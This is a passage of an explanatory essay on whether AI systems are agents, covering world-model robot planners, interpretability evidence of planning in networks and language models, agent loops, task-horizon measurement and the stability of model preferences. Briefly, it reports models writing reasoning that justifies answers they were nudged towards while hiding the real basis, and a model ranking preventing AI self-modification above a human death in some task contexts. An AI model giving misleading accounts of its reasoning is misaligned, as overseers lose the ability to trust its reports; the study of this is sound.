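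The goal is a photograph of the desired result. To choose a movement, the program draws 800 random candidates, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph. It then draws a new batch around those. After ten rounds, it makes the chosen movement, takes another camera image and starts over. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan. In the tests where this was measured, the program planned only one movement ahead, and a movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres.

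Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. It always reached the target position when it only had to move the arm. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials and did the same with the box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for a program that imitated human operators.

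For these pick-and-place tasks, however, people supplied the final photograph and two intermediate ones, the first showing the object in the gripper and the second showing it near its destination. The program switched from one photograph to the next on a fixed timetable. It needed the intermediate photographs because the arm often has to make the scene look less like the final photograph before it can match it. If the final photograph shows the cup on the right with the arm beside it, a planner that only tries to match that photograph will move the arm to the right and leave the cup behind.

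*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system that finds the intermediate steps itself. It adds a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps. One planner uses this model to find a route to the final picture. The first predicted state on that route becomes the sub-goal for a second planner, which works out the individual movements. The table compares results for picking up and placing an object. The first row comes from a separate set of trials.

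| System | Photographs supplied | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Two intermediate and one final | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | One final | 0% | 0% |
| Planner with two levels | One final | 70% | 60% |

The two-level planner is an advance in agency as well as in robotics. It pursues a state that no person asked for, because its own model predicts that the state lies on the way to the goal. The final goal still comes from the person who takes the photograph.

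Later in 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained larger models of this family, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot (*RoboJEPA*). Given a single goal image, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real arm. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which predicts in terms of separate objects, reports success in 86.1% of attempts at four kinds of robot-arm task, against 35.2% for a later version of V-JEPA 2. Its developers built the benchmark themselves, so these figures cannot be compared with those in the table.

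### LeCun's case for prediction, and Mitchell's complaint

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, argues that a system that acts should be able to predict the consequences of its actions. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's "agentic" systems can do this, and that acting without this ability is a bad method and may be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), contrast two ways to build an agentic system. One goes straight from the present state to an action, with no way to imagine its effect. The other uses a world model to search for actions that accomplish the task. LeCun places agents based on language models in the first group, but that claim about how they work internally needs separate evidence.

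LeCun's requirement would be too strict as a definition of agency. It would exclude model-free learners, which have a reasonable claim to minimal agency, and it is unclear whether a finished Dreamer 4 would meet it. It is more convincing as advice about building systems that can handle new tasks safely. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives it some support, at least for systems that have to achieve a wide range of goals. LeCun also has a commercial interest, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to develop world models.

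LeCun distinguishes between predicting a system in order to control it and generating video of it. In his slides, he says that world models should predict the results of actions in an abstract representation, and should not be simulators, digital twins or video generators. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. Nobody could measure all those details, and the prediction works better without them. Similarly, a robot that has to lift a cup needs to predict where the cup will go, but not how the light will fall on the tablecloth.

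Assran and colleagues tested something close to this distinction by planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model they had adapted to predict the effects of a robot's movements. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates per round as V-JEPA 2, and it never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This is good evidence that planning by generating video takes a lot of computation, but weaker evidence that a video model cannot learn what control requires, because the researchers adapted a rival's model themselves and gave it fewer candidates to choose from.

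Dreamer 4 suggests that a world model can generate detailed video and still be useful for learning to act. A person can play in the video as in the real game, and human players completed 14 of 16 set tasks there, such as digging a pit or riding a boat. The same model was used to train a successful policy. It works with compressed frames, but the compression is trained to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, which LeCun advises against. The computation needed to generate video matters less in this design because Dreamer 4 generates it during training, not before every move.

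The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has complained that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. The complaint applies to the way people often use the term, though not to LeCun's definition, which specifies what a world model has to predict. MuZero's model predicts values and moves, Dreamer 4's predicts compressed video, and V-JEPA 2's predicts abstract features. Zhu adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Saying that a system makes mistakes because it has no world model therefore only restates the failure, unless we know which predictions the system cannot make and whether being able to make them would prevent the mistakes.

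Accurate prediction is not enough either. Zhu points out that a network that represented every scene identically could predict the next representation perfectly, but would be useless for choosing what to do. Developers have to prevent this "collapse" during training. A better test is whether the predictions help the system act. Zholus and colleagues found that models with smaller prediction errors also planned more successfully, but they measured every model's errors in the representation of one fixed network, so no model could improve its score by representing scenes in a way that made them easier to predict.

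### What this means for the fourth premise

MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both choose by forward search, so the fourth premise of the argument for artificial agency is true. Their engineers wrote the search, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour, and both systems learned their models from data. Dreamer 4, as its makers ran it, does not support the premise, but the other two systems do. An opponent of the argument should therefore accept the fourth premise and object to another, for example by denying that the numbers in these models represent anything, or that selecting the best number is acting for a reason.

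V-JEPA 2 shows how little such a reason can involve. The system favours a movement if it would make the camera's view more like a goal photograph. The person who took the photograph may want the table cleared before dinner, but the system represents neither dinner nor the person's wish. Given a photograph of the cup on the floor, it would pursue that goal just as readily. MuZero cannot be given a new goal in this way, and Dreamer 4 can switch only among the tasks its designers defined.

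The systems also work in narrow domains. MuZero's designers did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, although getting a diamond takes thousands of actions.

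Long predictions are a more general problem. Each predicted step becomes the input for the next, so small errors accumulate, while the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* measured the effect in a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. As the goal moved from 25 to 75 time steps away, an ordinary planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17%. With a second level of planning, it fell from 89% to 61%. MuZero can partly avoid the problem by estimating the value of a position without playing the game to its end, but the robot planners have only their predictions and a picture of the goal. If those predictions become unreliable after a few seconds, the robot cannot pursue a much later goal unless someone supplies the steps in between.

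## Planning inside networks that were not designed to plan

MuZero and V-JEPA 2 choose by forward search because their engineers wrote the search. Most neural networks have no search written into them. Their designers decide the network's size and what training will reward or correct, and training sets the weights, of which a large language model has billions. Such a network might learn to predict and compare outcomes if that improved its results, or it might learn many rules of thumb that lead to much the same behaviour. The goal-conditioned network at the junction could have passed the devaluation test either way, so researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to tell which it learned.

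### Reading a network and changing it

A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. Probing means training a second, much simpler program to predict something of interest from those numbers. Most probes are linear: for each possible answer they multiply every number by a weight, add up the results, and pick the answer with the highest total. Suppose a network steers the delivery robot, and two of its internal numbers are 3 and 1 while the robot is still some way from the junction. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 for "left", and 0 and 1 for "right", gets

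left: 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3

right: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

and predicts a left turn. If such predictions come true on trip after trip, the network's activity contains information about a turn that the robot has not yet made.

However, the network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos requires no plan. Similarly, a speedometer accurately shows a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand will not slow the car down.

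In an intervention, researchers change the numbers inside a network while it is running and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. Adding 4 to the robot's second number changes the pair from 3 and 1 to 3 and 5, so the probe now predicts a right turn. If the robot does turn right, those numbers help to control its steering. If it still turns left, the probe had only found a by-product of the decision. Careful experimenters also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can alter what almost any network does.

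A successful intervention does not prove forward search, because the altered state could be part of a stored habit, which the network also uses. The evidence must also show that the state represents what an action would lead to, and that the network compared that outcome with an alternative.

### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that plays a version with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. The network had learned from reward over 250 million steps, and nobody had given it a world model or a search procedure. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design behave like planners, for instance by solving more puzzles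 when they have extra time to compute, but rules of thumb might also have explained that behavior.

Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The board doesn't show these facts, because they depend on the network's later moves. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, so a probe of one layer needs only 160 weights (32 × 5) and has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes predicted both facts far better from these numbers than similar probes did from the board alone.

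Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the grid. The arrows tended to form routes from the boxes to the targets, and these routes grew as the network computed, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the arrows first marked a short route that would not work, then a longer one that would. The network normally runs three rounds of computation for each move. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

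For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short path. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short path, and for the first square of the long path they added the weights for the direction that leads onto that square. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same for the route along which the player pushes a box. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the longer route.

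| Layer altered | Longer walk | Longer walk, random change | Longer push | Longer push, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, but the targeted ones worked much better in every case. The targeted changes also altered which squares the network predicted it would use, rather than simply forcing a move. In the paper's examples, the arrows shifted to form a new route, and the player followed it.

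Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The interventions are strong evidence that the network's plans guide what it does. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one, and Bush and colleagues did not find where the network represents one route as better than another. The network's design may also have helped it learn to plan, because its internal values are laid out like the game's grid and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

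Even so, the result changes how we should classify model-free learners, because "model-free" describes how a system was trained, and the trained system may still contain a planner. The Sokoban network was trained with model-free methods, like the robot with its stored values of 9 and 4.8, but unlike that robot, it represents what its moves will lead to and uses this to choose them.

### A street map without a route planner

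Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned by acting, language models learn mostly by predicting how a sequence continues, and it is less obvious why that should teach them anything about the world behind the sequence. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that this representation was linear and that researchers could manipulate it, as Ma and Rui (2026) recount in *Where's the Plan?*. The network therefore kept track of the game, but this is less than planning, since a player can know where the pieces are and still choose moves without thinking ahead.

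Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, questioned whether such networks have a coherent world model. They converted records of Manhattan taxi rides into lists of turns, and trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The networks nearly always gave a legal turn, and usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

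Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is a poor test of whether a network has a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. A stricter test takes two different routes to the same corner and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both, as it should if it represents them as ending in the same place. The taxi networks did badly on this test. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' directions also broke down when the researchers forced detours, much as a driver who had memorised routes without learning how the streets connect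 would get lost after a road closure.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map of the city inside one of these networks, which had learned from random drives (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the network's activity, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. They also showed that the network uses this information, by replacing its representation of the taxi's current corner with that of another corner, one move from the destination, in 200 test scenes. In 93% of them, the network gave the turn that would have been right from the new corner. It never gave that turn without the replacement, and it did so in only 8% of scenes when the replacement corner was chosen at random.

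Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network fails because it loses track of its location on the map. It stores thousands of corners as overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the current corner weakens, another can take over, and the network may give a turn that is legal only at the wrong corner. This happens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never occurred in training. Continually strengthening the correct pattern raised the network's success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of location therefore explains some of the failures, but the network still failed on more than a quarter of the detours.

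The same methods found much poorer maps in the networks trained on shortest routes:

| Training routes | Corners identified at least 90% of the time | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random drives | 99.6% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still seems right for the first two networks, and a network's good directions are weak evidence that it has a good map. In a later paper from 2025, Vafa and others found that such networks tend to group together situations that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the random-drive network too, but they think it is partly useful, because a network that confuses two corners with the same exits will still give a legal turn.

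Even the network with the good map may not plan its routes. Besides the map, Beckmann and colleagues found a kind of compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass on another direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the network still gave legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The network seems to favour legal turns that point towards its goal. It largely represents where each turn leads, but the experiments show only that it uses this information to update its position after a turn, not that it compares several turns beforehand. A system can therefore have an accurate world model, and use it, without choosing its actions by forward search.

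### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network to separate the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, although it produces one word at a time and could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

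When they then suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. In another test, they injected a chosen word into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out two limits that the Anthropic researchers also acknowledged. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and they could not tell whether the model had written the others without planning or their tools had missed the plan.

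Hanna and Ameisen turn this finding into a definition. A model plans if it has a representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that the word fits. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. Among Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) chose "an" reliably. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the correct article less likely when it was "an", and strengthening them helped smaller models that had chosen the wrong article.

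Longer plans were much rarer. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme led to it no better than the words in the original lines did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more generous verdict in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They could change the rhyme in most of them by altering the activity at one point near the end of the first line. When they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word, it matched the missing rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal in such models. However, the alteration often worked at the last word of the first line. A model that improvised by looking back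 at that word would also change its rhyme if its record of the word were altered.

Ma and Rui separated these possibilities by copying a model's activity from one poem into another, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, copying at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although probes could read the coming rhyme there too. Someone relying on probes would have concluded that all three models plan at the line break, but only Gemma used the information there. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because Llama is more than twice as large as Gemma.

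Jacopin failed to find the line-break plan in four smaller models. Strengthening a rhyme word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Copying all the activity at the line break from a poem with another rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. Jacopin regards this as a limit on the Anthropic result rather than a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the tools less detailed than Anthropic's.

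These studies show that some language models select a word in advance and prepare for it, but the ability varies with the model and the task. Outsiders cannot fully check the most striking case because Anthropic keeps the model private. The models that companies now run as agents are much more capable than any of those studied. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for text it generates itself, so it has to continue from its mistake.

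What the model does in the rabbit example is closer to having an intention than to forward search. The planned word guides the words before it, as a settled plan guides a person's conduct on Bratman's view. Two candidate words were active at once, but that does not show that the model predicted the line each would lead to and chose the better one. Defending the argument that planning systems act for reasons would require evidence of that comparison.

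### Plans written out in text

A language-model agent can also plan in writing. Suppose a shop asks one to repair its billing program. Before changing anything, the agent writes that editing a shared piece of code would break the refunds page, but making a separate copy would not. It then decides to make a copy and does so. If the written predictions determined what it did, this was forward search. The predictions were in sentences instead of hidden numbers, but Craik's account of thought as reasoning with symbols allows for that.

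But the text might not have determined anything. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Later research found the same in newer models trained to reason. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about Anthropic's research, compared this with the rhyme. In one arithmetic example, Claude seemed to settle on a number first and then find steps that led to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that such a model does plan, because it selects the answer in advance and writes towards it. But the plan is then hidden, and the reasons on the page are not the ones that produced the answer.

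Experimenters can again intervene to test whether the agent's written reasoning guides its choice, and text is easier to change than hidden activity. They could edit the prediction in the agent's note so that making the copy causes problems for the refunds page and editing the shared code does not. If the agent still makes the copy, something other than the prediction determined its choice. Switching to the shared code would show that the prediction matters, but it would not be conclusive evidence of planning, because a model trained to continue text might simply act out whatever the note implies. Stronger evidence would come from an agent that ran a test, found that the edited prediction was false, and revised its plan. Each kind of task would need its own experiment, because the same agent could follow its written reasoning in one and rationalise in another.

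LeCun's claim that agents based on language models act without imagining the effects may be true of many individual steps, but it is not true of an agent that writes down what each option would lead to and acts on the comparison. That agent's predictions may still be worse than those of a system built to model its surroundings.

### The model, the loop, or both

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the loop, runs the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and calls it again. The loop may also keep notes and files between calls. Would the agent be the model or the loop?

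In some arrangements, the loop compares the options. It might prompt the model to propose five repairs and to predict and score the result of each, then carry out the repair with the highest score. As in MuZero, the choice then belongs to the whole system, and the model has the role of the learned functions. In other arrangements, the model compares the options in its own text and the loop only passes messages. The model then contributes most of what matters for acting for a reason, but it still needs the loop to affect anything and to receive the results.

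Suppose the operators of the shop's agent replace its model three hours into a task. The new model reads in the notes that the copy is half finished and completes it. Something has carried out the whole plan, and it cannot have been either model. Conversely, a company can run one model in thousands of loops at once, each with a different task. It would be odd to say that a single agent was pursuing them all, even apart from the worry that one model can take on many personas. The best candidate for the agent is therefore the running combination of model, loop and notes, at least when we ask who is carrying out a particular task. People also depend on things outside their heads, such as diaries, but a person without her diary can still act, whereas a model without any loop can only produce text.

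### What task length measures

The research organisation METR measures how long a task such systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent spends working. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and that METR then fits a curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. If an agent succeeded at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would be four hours. Its odds of success would fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over two doublings of task length. On that curve the odds halve with each doubling, so the agent would succeed at 20% of 16-hour tasks.

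*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true horizon could be considerably higher.

This is indirect evidence about how the system chooses its actions. A programmer can finish a long job by making a small change, running the tests, reading the error message and fixing the error. Each step requires some skill, but the programmer doesn't have to predict far ahead, because the tests reveal each mistake soon after it happens. Brooks's robots crossed a room in a similar way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a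 better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is useful whether or not a system foresees them. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not show that the system plans either, because a system that contains a world model might not use it to choose its actions.

Tasks with irreversible steps would be more informative. An agent with one chance to move a company's records to a new system could not rely on trial and error, just as a Sokoban player cannot undo a mistake by pulling a box out of a corner. Repeated success at unfamiliar tasks like this would be much better evidence of prediction, particularly if changing the agent's written or hidden predictions changed what it did.

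Long horizons are better evidence of goal-directedness. A system that keeps trying to repair a program through dozens of errors and changes of approach is maintaining a goal against disturbance, which is what Dung's lowest level of goal-directedness requires. According to Epoch AI, METR runs most models inside its own loop, so the evidence is again about the model and loop together, not the model alone.

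The 2024 paper *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* argued that the language models of its time were not agents. On its account, an agent's history, adaptable repertoire of behaviour and surroundings shape its actions and goals, which change all three in turn. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record of it clearly does not meet this description. But the paper suggested that memory and specialised tools might supply some of what was missing, and language-model agents now have both. When an agent has spent hours on a billing program, the files it has altered, the results it has obtained and the notes it has written all affect what it does next.

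It is doubtful whether the agent's repertoire grows, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. Anything the agent learns during that time has to go into its notes or the text it is currently processing. An agent with good notes may repair the same shop's software much faster in its second week than in its first. The model itself has learned nothing since its training ended, so the agent's repertoire has grown only if the notes count as part of the agent. In that case, the agent comes close to meeting the 2024 standard.

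## Whether the system has one coherent set of aims

Butlin's criterion for acting for a reason applies to one choice at a time. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an agent also needs some coherence among its goals. Without it, a system can keep undoing with one action what it achieved with another.

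### Why realists have to add the requirement

Behaviour-based accounts of agency already include coherence. On the intentional stance, ascribing a goal to a system has to help predict its behaviour, and it helps little if the system works towards the goal and then against it an hour later. Shea adds that biologists rely on coherence in the same way when they treat an organism as a rational agent to make sense of its evolved traits.

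Realists judge whether a system is an agent by looking for internal states that represent goals and a process that calculates how to achieve them. Each state could have a definite content, and each calculation could be correct, even if the goals conflicted. So realists who think agents must be coherent have to add coherence as a separate condition.

Suppose the delivery robot has two goals. It should get a parcel to an office and keep the corridor outside clear, but the only place to leave the parcel is in the corridor. Achieving either goal is worth 10, multiplied by a weight the robot gives that goal. In the mail room, where its camera shows parcels, it gives delivery a weight of 0.7 and the clear corridor 0.3. In the corridor, where its camera shows an obstacle, the weights are reversed. Each trip subtracts 1 from the robot's total.

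in the mail room: deliver the parcel, 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6; leave it, 0.3 × 10 = 3

in the corridor: take the parcel back, 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6; leave it, 0.3 × 10 = 3

The robot delivers the parcel, carries it back and starts again, so after a hundred trips the parcel is where it started. On Butlin's account the robot acts for a reason each time, because it chooses each trip by comparing predicted outcomes. If its two weights were fixed, at any values, it would make at most one trip.

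The robot would waste less effort if it were a worse planner. If it could not work out how to pick a parcel up off the floor, it would leave the parcel in the corridor, and one of its goals would stay achieved. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of his argument from April 2026, Shea argues more generally that the threat of self-undermining behaviour grows as the mechanisms for choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex.

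But he accepts that more sophisticated planning promotes some coherence. If the robot searched two trips ahead and predicted how its weights would change in the corridor, it would foresee bringing the parcel back. By its present weights, the round trip would be worth 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 3 for staying put, so it would not set out. But to foresee this, it would need to model its own future choices as well as corridors and parcels.

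Shea deliberately keeps the idea of coherence loose. In his example, a person at a buffet wants both food and her friends' good opinion, and has to weigh the two relatively consistently. The weight she gives each can still change. If she stops wanting food once she has eaten, that does not make her earlier meal a mistake. The robot's weighting, by contrast, changes merely because its camera points at something else.

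Shea also says that substantial incoherence is normal in people, so he treats coherence as one way in which systems can be more or less agentive. This seems right, because strictly requiring coherence would exclude most people. But it also means that the shuttling robot may still be acting on each trip, even though it has no aim that lasts through the day.

### What intentions add to planning

People often keep their aims steady by making a decision and sticking to it. Michael Bratman holds that an intention, unlike a desire, commits a person to a course of action. A woman who has decided to take the train on Friday stops comparing it with driving. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that, on this view, an existing commitment filters an agent's options, so the agent does not reconsider every possible action at every moment. According to *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously,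 or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), Bratman also holds that intentions store the results of deliberation and let a person coordinate with her future self. The woman can arrange to meet a friend at the station because she can rely on being there.

Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted these ideas early. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque specified when an agent may drop a goal. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three strategies in 1991, according to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020). A blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver a parcel until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded one also stops if it believes delivery is impossible, and an open-minded one stops if it no longer has the goal.

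Experiments suggest that people stick with a goal even after an equally desirable one becomes easier to reach. In *Intention beyond desire* (2023), participants played games in which they had to reach one of two equally desirable destinations. Suppose one is 10 steps to a player's left and the other is 10 steps to her right. She takes 3 steps left, but an unexpected drift then carries her 4 steps right, leaving the left-hand destination 11 steps away and the right-hand one 9. A planner that only maximises reward would now head right, but people tended to persist with their original destination. They also avoided paths that would have kept many options open. In an earlier study by the same group, also titled *Intention beyond Desire*, people formed their next plan before finishing the current one, unlike an optimal reward-maximising program.

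A planner that recomputes everything at each step has none of the three functions described above. It does not store its decision, so the decision cannot rule out options later or serve as a fixed point for further plans. V-JEPA 2, the robot-arm system that plans towards a photograph, works this way. It still behaves coherently because the photograph stays the same (or changes on a timetable that people set) and the reasons for its last movement usually still hold. But a robot that recomputes may keep switching between two parcels if they are worth almost the same and its estimates fluctuate. It could avoid this by switching only when the alternative is clearly better, which would be a simple form of commitment.

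*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses reinforcement learning to criticise two of Bratman's claims. One is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The paper in effect equates planning with forward search, which is a way of deliberating, so an intention can at best arise at the same time as planning. Its evidence that people plan this way comes from tasks in which a first choice affects which options are likely to come next. People's first choices reflect both those probabilities and the value of the later options.

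The other claim is that forming an intention moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper replies that a model-based system selects ends and means together. This is clearly true of the delivery robot, which cannot choose the left-hand parcel and only then work out how to reach it, because the 0.9 chance of getting there is part of what makes left the better choice.

The criticism is less effective against Bratman's account of what intentions do once a person has them. Someone can decide to spend August in Lisbon before she knows how to get there, and the decision then limits what she considers next. On the paper's account, this would be simulation at a coarser grain, since a planner can bundle many small movements into one "option". But in the usual version of that method, a system that has chosen an option follows it until a stopping condition is met, which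 is a small commitment. Bratman may therefore be right that intentions hold a plan together, even if he is wrong about when they arise.

A language-model agent can do some of this with its notes. If the shop's agent writes that it will make a separate copy of the code, the note stores that decision, and the agent can plan its later steps around it. If the agent then acts on what it wrote, it comes closer in this respect to Bratman's account than V-JEPA 2 does.

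### How stable a language model's preferences are

The same network can play a nurse in one conversation and a burglar in the next, and a new prompt can give it a new goal. Several studies have found that assigning a persona reliably changes the values a model expresses. This is expected of a system told to play a part, so it is more informative to ask whether a model has stable preferences when nobody has assigned it a persona.

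The main evidence that it does comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the formula

probability of preferring x to y = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

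where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of such triples would be cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

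Their checks changed the wording, language and order of the questions, but not the task the model was doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices inside four tasks: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the results with those from the question asked on its own, using five models and 50 of the outcomes. The overall ranking stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

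The trade-offs were less stable than the order in which models ranked outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues calculated how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

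These shifts do not seem to be random. In a separate test, models compared countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's preferences in 37% of the comparisons between contexts. Rewording the question did so in 10% of cases, and changing the randomness of the model's output in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context, which is some evidence against the view that greater capability brings one coherent set of values.

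But the average outcome moved only 2.5 places in a ranking of 50, and what a model writes can change without its preferences changing. A person might write different things in a school essay and a video script because she expects different readers. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences shift or only their guesses about what the user expects. If only the guesses shift, the models could have stable aims that these choices do not reveal.

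Other studies also find preferences that are only partly consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' rate of choosing the long-term option varied by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' hardly changed. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) identified 169 cases in which a model consistently preferred a different research direction from the one a paper's authors recommended. When the researchers varied the prompt in four ways, the models kept 66.9% to 80.5% of these preferences.

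### Whether agents keep the goals they are given

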